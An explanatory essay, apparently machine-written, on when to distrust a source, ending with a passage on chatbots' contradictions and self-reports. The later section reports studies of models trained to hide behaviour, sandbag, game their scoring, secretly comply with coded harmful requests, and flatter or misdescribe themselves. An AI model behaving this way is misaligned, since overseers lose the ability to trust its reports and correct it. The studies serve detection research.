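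In the simulations, 50 hearers in a network occasionally received evidence about a true claim. Only some of them told their neighbours what they thought once they were fairly sure, and only some revised their trust over time. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, hearers who talked and revised their trust were well ahead after about 20 rounds, but those who talked and held their trust fixed had overtaken them by the end of the 50 rounds. In some runs, the hearers who revised their trust had split into camps that stayed apart because each treated the other's reports as evidence for its own view.

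von Sydow and colleagues argue that even isolated hearers would eventually overtake both talking groups, though they didn't run the simulation long enough to see it. They also disagreed among themselves about how to interpret the results. If the claim is that there is a tiger in the forest, the early lead may be worth more than accuracy later. With very reliable evidence the groups didn't split at all. And in earlier simulations of isolated hearers, revising trust did some good when they began with some relevant knowledge.

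Self-contradiction is a safer reason for distrust than disagreement, because it doesn't depend on the visitor's own opinions. He loses that advantage if his list of the source's "errors" includes every time she disagreed with him.

The distrust is even harder to correct when someone plants it in advance. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes *epistemic bubbles* from *echo chambers*, which people often confuse. Members of an epistemic bubble don't hear outside voices, perhaps only because all their friends read the same newspapers. Members of an echo chamber may hear outsiders all the time, but insiders have taught them that outsiders are dishonest or unreliable. Telling someone what he has missed is enough to burst a bubble, but it can make matters worse in an echo chamber.

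Suppose the guide tells the visitor, "The shopkeepers will say that the museum is closed. They want you to stay and spend money." When a shopkeeper does say that the museum is closed, the guide's prediction has come true, so the visitor dismisses the shopkeeper and trusts the guide a little more. Nguyen credits this idea to the philosopher Endre Begby, who calls it *evidential preemption*. If the shopkeepers really were lying, the guide's warning would be useful and the visitor would be right to reason this way, so he is not being stupid.

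Nguyen therefore thinks that a person can be trapped through no fault of his own, especially if he grew up in an echo chamber. The way out is to suspend his beliefs about whom to trust and start again, provisionally trusting everyone. Nguyen admits that few people would see a reason to do this. Derek Black, the son of a neo-Nazi and a young star of white nationalist radio, was one who did. He began by trusting an outsider, a Jewish fellow student who kept inviting him to dinner, rather than by accepting better evidence, and he eventually left the movement.

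A blacklist can create an echo chamber if the sources a hearer still trusts decide who goes on it. For example, a visitor should be wary if his only evidence against the shopkeepers comes from his guide.

### Wikipedia's deprecated sources

Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of sources that other editors should normally not cite. They call such sources *deprecated*. (They reserve the word "blacklist" for a stricter measure, mainly against spam, which stops anyone from saving a page with a link to the site.) As Wikipedia's deprecated sources page stood in October 2021, the main criteria and effects were these:

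- The source fails Wikipedia's standards of reliability in nearly all circumstances.
- Editors cite it often or keep arguing about it. They rarely bother to list an obvious case such as *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper.
- Editors have held an open discussion and reached a consensus.
- Anyone who then tries to cite the source usually gets a warning, which an established editor can override. A program usually removes links that new or unregistered users add.
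- Editors may still cite the source for its own views, and should judge existing citations case by case.

The second criterion shows what the policy is for. Editors write that deprecation exists mainly to save time, and that a deprecated source need not be worse than sources nobody has listed. This fits the argument about the value of asking. The policy is justified because it spares editors from repeating the same dispute, and even a very bad source causes no such disputes if nobody cites it.

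The *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, became the first source on the list on 8 February 2017. Wikipedia's editors cited its "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". They had been discussing its reliability since at least early 2015, according to a Wikimedia Foundation statement in Press Gazette, so they were responding to a long record rather than one bad story. A rival newspaper replied that the editors seemed to dislike the *Mail*'s opinions more than its inaccuracy. TeeVeeed, Milowent and Forsyth (2017), writing in Wikipedia's own newspaper, reported that some editors objected to the press calling the decision a "ban", and that many had already avoided the *Mail* for years.

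BetaNews' *Wikipedia bans use of Daily Mail as a source* quotes the closing statement's answers to two objections raised by participants in the discussion. The first objection was that the *Mail* might have been more reliable in the past. According to the statement, this was possible but likely to matter very rarely. The second was that it was unfair to single out one bad source. The statement left that question to other discussions, which was reasonable, since the existence of other bad newspapers doesn't make the *Mail* any better.

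Wikipedia's policy avoids much of the evidence trap. The guide speaks to the visitor only when he asks, but the *Mail* publishes every day whether or not Wikipedia cites it, so editors can keep comparing its stories with other papers'. They can also reopen a decision, as they did with the *Mail* in 2019, when they upheld it. But the policy page sets no expiry date, and editors who never cite a newspaper have fewer chances to notice if it has improved.

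Some entries are narrower than the general rule. One website is deprecated only for what it has published since 12 March 2014, and a note about *The Sun*, another British tabloid, records that some editors consider it reliable for sport. Limiting a domain-wide loss of trust by date or subject probably fits the evidence better than a verdict on a whole newspaper.

Under one provision, editors may assume that a claim is incorrect if it appears in a deprecated source but not in more reliable ones. Unreliability alone doesn't seem to justify this when the source is right more often than wrong, because its reporting a claim should make the claim more likely. A better justification is that the lack of coverage elsewhere is also evidence. Newspapers usually follow up a competitor's story if it is important and true, so a story that appears in only one paper is suspect. This reasoning works for major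 news but not for minor facts that other papers wouldn't have bothered to print.

### The best case for blacklisting

Nobody has time to weigh every source. Nguyen worries about echo chambers but still defends using quick tests to decide whom to ignore. If someone supports therapy to change people's sexual orientation, he discounts their views on all social and moral topics. Such a test will sometimes exclude a person who is right about something else, but a hearer with plenty of other sources loses little, like the visitor who has a better guide. Repeated contradiction is a good test because it is easy to notice, but not when the hearer has no other source, as when the guide is the only person in town who knows the bus times.

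The argument for blacklisting is stronger against deliberate deceivers. All the calculations above treat a source's errors as scattered at random over its claims, but a deceiver chooses where to put them. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from each other and partly from earlier honest sales. Most of what such a seller says is true, so spot checks on small purchases would make him look more reliable. A buyer who weighs his word by his average reliability will therefore be misled when the most money is at stake.

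It makes sense to stop listening to someone like that altogether. *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* goes further and argues that in a bad enough environment, building an echo chamber may be a person's best defence against systematic deception. Nguyen agrees that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have done well to distrust most people around him. But someone inside a harmful echo chamber would describe his own situation the same way.

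Repeated contradiction does little to identify these deceivers, so the visitor should have some sign of a motive, such as the café's commission, before blacklisting the guide as a liar. If the visitor has only the contradictions, probation is enough.

Blacklisting may also make sources behave better. Jøsang and Ismail borrow the phrase "shadow of the future" from the political scientist Robert Axelrod to describe how expected future dealings discourage cheating now. Suppose the café pays the guide 2 for each lie, and each later tour earns her 5. If half her lies are discovered and she loses one tour each time, she loses an average of 2.5 per lie, which is more than the café pays her. If only one lie in twenty is discovered, the ban must last more than eight tours to outweigh the payment. The ban doesn't have to be permanent in either case, and a ban that ends gives her a reason to behave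 well afterwards.

A visitor who is leaving on Friday can't deter a source by blacklisting her unless he tells other visitors and she knows that he will. She must also be unable to escape her record, which online sellers can often do by taking a new name. Even then, the threat works only on what she can control, so it may persuade her to check the opening hours or refuse a commission but won't improve her memory.

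Threatening to blacklist guides for any contradiction can also backfire. A guide who discovers at noon that she gave the wrong hours in the morning is then safer repeating the mistake than correcting it. Visitors who want accurate guides should let her withdraw the first answer without penalty, and threaten only guides who withdraw neither answer when someone points out the conflict.

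## What counts as one source when the speaker is an AI model

When a visitor stops asking a museum guide for information, it is clear which source he has stopped using. With a chatbot this is less clear. Suppose a chatbot tells him that the museum is open on Mondays, but tells his wife, who asks on her own phone, that it is closed. This is a self-contradiction only if both answers came from one source, rather than from two sources that disagree.

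A chatbot runs on a *language model*, a program that produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training on an enormous amount of text sets the model's *weights*, the numbers from which it calculates how likely each token is to come next. The weights are the same in every conversation, but the *context* varies. This is the text the model is continuing, including the company's instructions and the conversation so far.

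Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, counts as a single speaker here. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, propose four levels at which to count, by analogy with software. The visitor can decide what to believe without choosing a level, but he needs to know what the two answers have in common and whether that could have caused the error.

### Five candidates

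| Candidate source | What its parts share | Where one error makes others likelier |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | Weights, context and the words produced so far | Later claims in the same answer |
| One conversation | Weights, instructions and the transcript | Later answers that build on the error |
| A persona | Weights and a character | Whatever that character would slant |
| A model version | Weights | The same question, and others with the same gap in training |
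| A product line | A name, and some training data and methods | Later versions, if the company kept what caused the error |

The software usually picks each token at random, favouring the likelier ones, so one question can produce many different answers. Each answer builds on its own earlier text, including any false claims. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers from a family of models of different sizes. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with eight billion weights, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model made fewer unsupported claims overall. Its rate was 29% after a supported claim, which implies about 50% after an unsupported one. The increase also appeared when Chakrabarti looked only at answers containing both kinds of claim,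 so hard topics don't fully explain it.

Among the robbery witnesses, a mistake about the beard was weak evidence of a mistake about the gun. A model's mistakes are different because its false claim becomes part of the text from which it produces the next claim. Chakrabarti prevented 21% to 60% of second false claims by using a stronger model to adjust the token probabilities between the first false claim and the second.

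In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain that a model producing a new token uses its internal results for all the earlier tokens in the conversation. They think a conversation, as run on one model, is a better candidate for a single mind than any piece of hardware, because a company may process successive replies in New York, Texas and California, and one chip may serve many conversations at once.

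Sometimes a company switches models partway through a conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ties the speaker to the thread of conversation, so the same speaker can continue after a switch. Beckmann and Butlin count two minds, because the new model has to process the transcript afresh and forms its own internal states. In practice, a false statement in the transcript can still mislead the new model, but a gap in the old model's training no longer gives the visitor a reason to doubt new answers.

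A user can also tell a model to play a part. If the model says the tower is haunted while playing a drowned monk, and later says as an ordinary assistant that there are no ghosts, the first statement was a performance, like the guide's on her evening tour. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish such shallow *roles* from *personas*, which are stable characters with their own values and beliefs. They cite experiments in which models playing historical figures kept most of their internal representations of what is true.

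A change of persona can affect far more of a model's answers. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. It then gave hostile, violent or deceptive answers to half of the test questions, while models trained on secure code gave none. Carefully written conversations can produce a similar change without retraining. If this happens in the visitor's conversation, he should doubt everything the model says after that, but he has much less reason to doubt what it tells his wife in a separate conversation.

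All conversations with one model version share its weights, so a falsehood learned in training can turn up in any of them. But conversations can also conflict because users have supplied different information. Beckmann and Butlin imagine two users who credibly tell the same persona incompatible things about a recent event. If one user writes that the museum has changed its hours and another writes that it hasn't, the model may give them opposite answers, which isn't evidence of a fault in the weights.

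A version also answers so many questions that it is bound to contradict itself. With the 1% error rate used earlier, a million yes-or-no questions asked twice each would produce about 20,000 contradictions. We therefore learn very little about a version from a screenshot of one contradiction, and much more from how often it contradicts itself.

*The Pando Problem* considers a still larger individual, a model family that keeps a name and a fairly consistent character through successive updates. A shared name is poor evidence of shared errors, because each update changes the weights. Models from different companies can also share errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared four models from two companies and found six questions out of 46 that every model got wrong. Shared training material, common misconceptions or flawed questions could explain this. The sample is small,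 but it suggests that someone who drops one company's products because they repeated a popular misconception may find the same misconception in a competitor's.

### Why models contradict themselves

The simplest reason a model contradicts itself is chance. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a medical question about what the drug sotorasib targets. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes gave the right answer, a protein variant called KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, because its probabilities were divided between them. A user should doubt that answer and anything that depends on it, but the split is weak evidence about the model's reliability on questions it answers the same way every time.

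Rewording a question can also change a model's answer, even when engineers turn the randomness off or nearly off. In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) asked models for the birth dates of 128 people and worded each request in 32 ways, for instance by swapping "date" for "day" or leaving out the initial capital. They measured consistency as the chance that two answers picked at random would match. GPT-4, the most consistent model, averaged 70.5% when they tested it in July 2023.

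Consistency was higher for famous people, with a correlation of 0.72 across the 128 people between average consistency and views of the person's Wikipedia page. A contradiction about an obscure poet's birthday is therefore a reason to doubt the model about other obscure people, but little reason to doubt it about Napoleon. This is a domain-wide loss of trust, but the domain is people about whom little has been written, rather than birthdays.

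Some of a model's contradictions recur each time it is tested. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested whether ten models agreed with their own answers when asked to evaluate them. Repeated tests of the same case usually gave the same result, with an average stability of 0.923, so chance can't explain most of the disagreements. If a model reliably gives an answer and reliably marks it wrong, the contradiction belongs to that version of the model and will affect other users who ask it for the same answer and evaluation.

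Models also change their answers under pressure. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, observes that when a user points out a false statement, a model usually withdraws it at once. This looks like a retraction and formally ends the conflict, but it is useful only if the model is less willing to withdraw a true statement. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and, when a user objects, withdraws 90% of its wrong answers and 60% of its right ones. An answer it withdraws is still 73% likely to be right.

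A visitor who has shown what he thinks should therefore doubt the model's later agreement with him on any subject, but this gives him no reason to doubt its answer to a neutral question in a new conversation. Prolonged pressure can change more than a single answer. Beckmann and Butlin describe a conversation that gradually steered a model towards talking about its own supposed experience, until it left its usual assistant persona and claimed to be conscious.

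### Disagreement as an error detector

Engineers use contradictions between a model's answers to find unreliable ones without rejecting the model itself. In a method called self-consistency, described in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), a model works through a problem several times and the software returns the most common answer. The method assumes that different lines of reasoning can reach the same right answer, while mistakes lead to different wrong ones.

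Farquhar and colleagues used the disagreement itself as a warning. Their measure, *semantic entropy*, works as follows:

1. The software puts one question to the model ten times, with the randomness on.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one.
3. It estimates the probability *p* of each group. In the simplest version, this is the group's share of the answers.
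4. It calculates the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, by multiplying each group's probability by its natural logarithm, adding the results and reversing the sign.
5. It treats a high score as a sign that the model's answer to this question is unreliable.

If all ten answers say the museum is open, the score is 0. If seven say open and three say closed, it is 0.61. Ten answers with ten different meanings would score 2.30.

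Step 2 can treat a difference in precision as a contradiction, as a visitor might with a rounded closing time. In one example, some answers gave the launch of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The software put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues also applied the method to biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared the claim with three new answers to each question. This identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was probably true. It is an example of local loss, since a reader can drop the doubtful claims and keep the rest of the biography.

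Researchers usually score such methods by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a cruder measure that treated differences in phrasing as disagreement.

Later results are more modest. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 sets of tasks. On question answering, semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66, depending on the model. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because *OpenHalDet* used different models and questions, and five samples instead of ten. Comparing repeated answers was still generally better than asking the model how confident it was. For one small model, three methods that compare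 repeated answers averaged 0.68 to 0.69 over all tasks, while the model's stated confidence averaged 0.58.

### Errors that come out the same every time

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, and warned that it would not catch errors a model makes consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how badly it fails on them. For each question a model got wrong, they generated 15 more answers, and called the error *self-consistent* if all 15 meant the same as the original. The table gives semantic entropy's AUROC on science questions.

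| Model | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.82 | 0.36 |

Some failure was inevitable, since Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of disagreement. Scores fall below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary a little, which makes them look more doubtful than wrong answers that never vary. It is more worrying that larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

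Newer and stronger models fit this pattern. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the American law school entrance exam. The leading models gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 97% of one test's questions, and they repeated their few errors all five times too. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, the leading models gave the same answer every time on 89% to 95%, while small models did so on only 35% to 45%. Replacing GPT-5's first answer to each question in that set with its majority answer corrected only 18 mistakes.

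*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering makes a model's errors more consistent. It also summarises Ding's results from 265,000 sampled answers. On a set of very hard science questions, the OpenAI model gpt-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time even when agreement among its 50 answers was above 0.8. In Jacomy and Borra's more encouraging results on birth dates, GPT-4 was right 54.4% of the time overall and 90.8% of the time when all 32 wordings produced the same date. But Falcon-7B, a weaker model, gave perfectly consistent dates for 20 people and was right about only one.

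How much weight agreement deserves therefore depends on the model and the difficulty of the question. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if two answers truly conflict, at least one must be wrong. A strong model whose answers rarely vary may give the visitor few such warnings, and its remaining errors will be more consistent, like those of the guide with an old leaflet.

A second model can help because it may have learned from different sources. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a detector that also examines a second model's internal activity as it processes the first model's answer. Adding the second model raised the detector's score on Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent science errors from 0.73 to 0.83 when the detector had been trained on other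 questions. Ding's six shared failures are a reason not to treat agreement between two models as proof.

Repeated sampling is also a weaker warning of error once an answer already contains a false claim. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. The visitor would do better to check a doubtful statement in a new conversation, where the earlier mistake is not in the context.

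### A speaker or an instrument

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of trust a model could lose. Pritchard distinguishes trust in people from trust in objects. A person who lets us down may have betrayed our trust, but a car that won't start has only disappointed us. To deserve trust as a person, an informant must at least say what she believes to be true. Pritchard's example is a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but they would feel betrayed if they learned that she didn't believe what she taught.

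In Pritchard's view, generative AI cannot meet this condition because it imitates human reasoning without understanding or believing anything. On this view, it is more like an instrument, such as a thermometer, than a speaker who can lie. It has no standing as a speaker to lose when it contradicts itself, but the contradiction may still show that it is faulty.

Pritchard thinks the instrument is untrustworthy anyway. Relying on an object is appropriate only if the result is *safe*, meaning it could not easily have been otherwise. A parachute that opens 99% of the time is still unsafe if a design flaw makes it very nearly fail every time. He argues that models are similar because they are usually right but can easily produce a falsehood. A user therefore cannot gain knowledge just by trusting a model, but can by checking its answers. On this account, the contradiction about the museum should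 barely change the visitor's behaviour, because he should have been checking the answers already.

This verdict seems too broad, because safety varies from question to question. If a model would give the right birth date however the user worded the question, its answer could not easily have been different. If it gives the right date in only 17 of 32 wordings, a user who gets the right date is lucky. Jacomy and Borra use a similar idea of luck to argue that models can sometimes know things, although they cannot recognise their own inconsistencies. Pritchard could reply that the user's basis for belief is that the model said so, and that this basis easily leads to false beliefs about other people's birthdays. Whether the user's belief is safe then depends on how broadly one describes the source, which is the generality problem again.

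Beckmann and Butlin dispute the claim that models have no beliefs. They cite research that found representations inside models that persist through a conversation and affect later words. For example, when Claude had to continue a poem after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the model began the next line, and steered that line towards the rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to an intention, and think other persistent representations work like beliefs. Chalmers similarly describes the models people talk to as quasi-agents with "quasi-beliefs".

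Models readily withdraw false statements, which Pritchard takes as a sign that they are indifferent to truth. This is weak evidence, since a nervous guide might give up a true belief when a visitor frowned. The research on internal states is stronger evidence, but it doesn't wholly support his opponents. Beckmann and Butlin also report that whether a model represents a claim as true can depend on its current persona. If these representations are beliefs, they belong to something less stable than a model version.

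Suppose a model does count as a speaker. If it gives both museum answers in one conversation, it loses its entitlement to both, as the guide did, and the visitor can ask it to explain or withdraw one. On Chalmers's view, the answers to the visitor and his wife come from two speakers, and neither has contradicted itself. Beckmann and Butlin also consider the view that one persona is a single mind across all its conversations. They don't find it especially strange for such a mind to hold contradictory beliefs in different conversations, and compare it to a person who believes different things at different times.

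In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further than Pritchard and argue that a model's words have no literal meaning because the model lacks the necessary intentions. If so, it asserts nothing and strictly cannot contradict itself. But a thermometer asserts nothing either, and it would still be wise to stop relying on one that reads 5 degrees and then 25 in the same cold room. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, similarly connects chatbots with scientific instruments.

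So the couple have the same evidence about the museum on all these accounts. The accounts differ more if the visitor points out the conflict and the model apologizes and says the museum is closed. If the model is a speaker, it has withdrawn one claim and is now committed to the other. If it is an instrument, the apology is one more reading, and the visitor has to find out how often such readings are right.

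## AI models' reports about their own dispositions

A museum visitor can check the opening hours a chatbot gave him by looking at the door, but it is harder to check what the chatbot tells him about itself. If he asks whether it would admit to not knowing the hours, and it says that it always does, its answer is a *self-report*, a source's statement about its own states, abilities or dispositions. A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a particular way under certain conditions.

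A model's reports about itself can contradict each other, as when a chatbot tells one user that it always admits ignorance and tells another that it sometimes guesses. They can also be consistent but false, as when the chatbot tells everyone that it always admits ignorance and then guesses anyway. It has not contradicted itself in the second case, because it has made only one claim. Asking a model the same question in several wordings can expose conflicting reports, but not a false report that stays the same.

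### Stable descriptions that don't match behaviour

Models' descriptions of themselves can be very stable and still poorly predict how they behave. Earlier researchers had mostly given models human personality tests, which might be the wrong questions for a chatbot. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) instead wrote 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time. The answers grouped into five traits, and scores barely changed from run to run.

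Contreras then gave the models 20 ordinary user requests, five times each. Three AI judges rated the 2,500 responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. If the self-reports were accurate, models that called themselves cautious should have looked cautious to the raters.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | AI judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
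| Deference (keeps to the request, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses doubtful requests) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers and offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average correlation | 0.09 | 0.51 |

With only 25 models, each figure in the middle column is rough. The one for verbosity could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. But the average is unlikely to be above 0.18. The human raters did pick up real differences, since the AI judges largely agreed with them. Raters were most reliable about guardedness, where the self-reports were no help. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it much more guarded.

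The stability also depended on keeping the same kind of question. When Contreras replaced direct statements with short scenarios about the same tendencies, the models' new ranking was unrelated to the original one.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) examines the advice models give. It turns 155 statements from personality questionnaires into 2,262 scenarios, each with two possible courses of action. In one, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked his savings or his work schedule. All ten people who judged the scenario preferred waiting, but Grok 4 told him to book the trip.

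Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' advice with their self-reports using only scenarios on which people disagreed, because a model might sensibly depart from its usual tendency when one option is clearly right. All 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of a seven-point scale of impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The midpoint of a questionnaire and half of a set of scenarios aren't the same threshold, so this comparison alone could mislead. However, the self-reports also often ranked the models in a different order than their advice did. Both the self-reports and the advice were stable. Where people were evenly divided, a model gave the same recommendation over 90% of the time on average.

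Some models contradict themselves when they describe their character. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as obedient and rebellious, with a separate request for each pair. They compared the results with how traits go together in people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. Closed models, whose weights are private, matched that pattern closely, while the open models' self-descriptions were noisier and contradicted themselves.

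Self-reports can be consistent and still false, so the closed models' fewer contradictions are not enough reason to trust them more. Prama and colleagues point out that these models claim to be precise but still make things up, and claim to be kind but still flatter users. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similar gap for preferences. A single ranking of outcomes predicted 94% of seven models' further choices between pairs, but the preferences failed to work as incentives.

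### Whether a self-report is about the model that gives it

A model could describe its own behaviour fairly well just by knowing how chatbots usually behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) separated this from self-knowledge. They ran nine behavioural tests on 12 models, counting three models twice because they were tested with and without reasoning. One test measured how often a model abandoned correct answers in each of many academic subjects when the user objected. The model also had to predict these rates, and Blandfort and Pawar calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates.

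| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its report about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
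| Other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

A user who wants to know how often a model gives in to pressure can learn more from how other models behave than from asking it. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text, and that nothing in their usual training rewards them for keeping track of their own tendencies. As far as the data can show, the larger models were no better at this than the small ones.

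On some of the tests, models behave so much alike that there is little individual behaviour to know about. But on two tests of whether a model follows a company's policies while doing a task, nearly all the measurable variation was specific to the model, and the correlations for self-reports were still only 0.01 and 0.08.

When a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This was the one clear effect of asking in the first person. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's answer of "I would not" should not reassure anyone. They recommend asking what a capable AI agent would do, which produces answers that are at least as accurate and less flattering.

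### Evidence that models do know something about themselves

The case against self-reports depends partly on what researchers ask. Broad personality traits predict specific actions badly in people too. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about particular behaviour, such as how they intended to play a card game, and then tested that behaviour in the same conversation. Answers to questions about broad personality predicted almost nothing. The correlation between stated intentions and behaviour was 0.67 for honesty about confidence, 0.47 for resisting social pressure and 0.22 for taking risks. Together these average 0.40, close to the usual figure for people's intentions.

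One exception was a test of implicit bias, where the correlation was −0.59, so stronger intentions to be unbiased went with more stereotyped answers. The correlation also varied widely by model, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

When a model states an intention and then acts in the same conversation, the statement is still in its context, so it may be influencing the behaviour as well as predicting it. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by moving the behaviour to a separate conversation. The link between statement and behaviour held for implicit bias and honesty but broke down for giving in to pressure, where the behaviour itself changed from one conversation to the next. If the visitor asks a chatbot how it will handle his objections, the answer may help him in that conversation, but it tells him very little about how the chatbot will respond to his wife in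 a separate one.

Other evidence comes from *fine-tuned* models, which researchers have trained further. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reviews several such results. Models that had learned to write insecure code could say so, although nobody had trained them to describe themselves. Models trained to predict their own responses did better than other models trained to predict the same responses. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, but does not accept that they do this by observing their own processing.

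These results are compatible with those of Blandfort and Pawar, who studied a different kind of prediction. They suggest that the computation that produces a single answer may contain what a model needs to predict that answer. But no single computation contains information about how often the model gives in over hundreds of conversations. When they fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, the models' predictions improved on similar questions, but the training also changed the behaviour, so a model could end up partly describing how it behaved before the training.

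The strongest evidence that accurate reports are possible comes from Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*. Their method has three steps:

1. They made hundreds of copies of one model and trained each to have a known quirk, such as adding errors when a user asks it to correct spelling.
2. They trained one small add-on, the *introspection adapter*, to make every copy describe its own quirk when asked.
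3. They attached the adapter to new models with behaviour that it had never seen.

Researchers tested the adapter on 56 models that had been trained to behave in a worrying way and not to admit it. With the adapter, 50 of them described their hidden behaviour correctly at least once. An automated investigator using the adapter included the right behaviour among its ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

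"At least once" matters because the adapter also produces many wrong descriptions. Nine other models had secretly learned to comply with harmful requests written in code. Only 7% to 28% of their reports were correct, depending on the model. But when a program collected the reports and ranked the most likely behaviours, the right one was in its top five 58% of the time. An investigator who dismissed the reports as soon as two of them conflicted would have missed the right behaviour.

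A single report from the adapter is still weak evidence. Two models that were hiding their abilities indicated this in 33% of their responses, but similar models that weren't hiding anything gave the same indication in 15.8%, so one such report only about doubles the odds that a model is hiding something. With the adapter, a model trained to exploit flaws in its own scoring reported 16 of its 52 habits, compared with two without it, but never mentioned the aim behind them.

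In all these cases someone had planted the behaviour on purpose. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied accidental side effects in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 publicly shared fine-tuned models and used 1,523 safety test prompts to measure whether each had become more or less willing to help with harmful requests than the original model. They then trained adapters to report the change. The adapters also worked to some extent on models and kinds of harm not included in their training, which would help a developer who doesn't know what to look for.

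A model contains at least some information about its own dispositions, and training against known answers can bring it out. An ordinary chatbot has no adapter trained this way, so the adapter's track record doesn't apply to the chatbot's own reports.

### One report, all self-reports or everything

These findings support withdrawing trust from everything an ordinary model says about its own dispositions. If the visitor withdrew trust only from two conflicting reports, he would go on believing the model's other reports about its conduct, which probably come from the same general picture of AI assistants and have the same flattering bias. He also shouldn't wait for a contradiction before doubting these reports. A report that barely predicts behaviour deserves little trust to begin with, so a conflict between two such reports gives him little new reason for doubt.

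Some self-reports may still be worth something, such as those about verbosity or about what the model intends to do in the current conversation. Larger models can also judge fairly well whether a particular answer of theirs is right, although comparing repeated answers is generally a better check.

None of this justifies distrusting everything the model says. The researchers didn't test whether models that misdescribe themselves are also worse on other subjects, and we have good reason to expect their answers on those subjects to be more reliable than their self-descriptions. A model learns about the Battle of Hastings from text about that battle, whereas most of what it has read about AI assistants concerns other systems or was written before it existed.

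### Claims about feelings

A model may also say that it enjoys a conversation, and many people dismiss such claims without treating them as testimony at all. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, argues that they have no principled grounds for doing so. He distinguishes four kinds of self-report:

| Kind | Example | How people usually treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | "I'm uncertain about this claim" | As useful data |
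| Preference or policy | "I would prefer not to generate this content" | As a fact about how the company set it up |
| Affective | "I find this problem interesting" | As mere words |
| Phenomenal | "There's something it's like to engage with this material" | As mere words |

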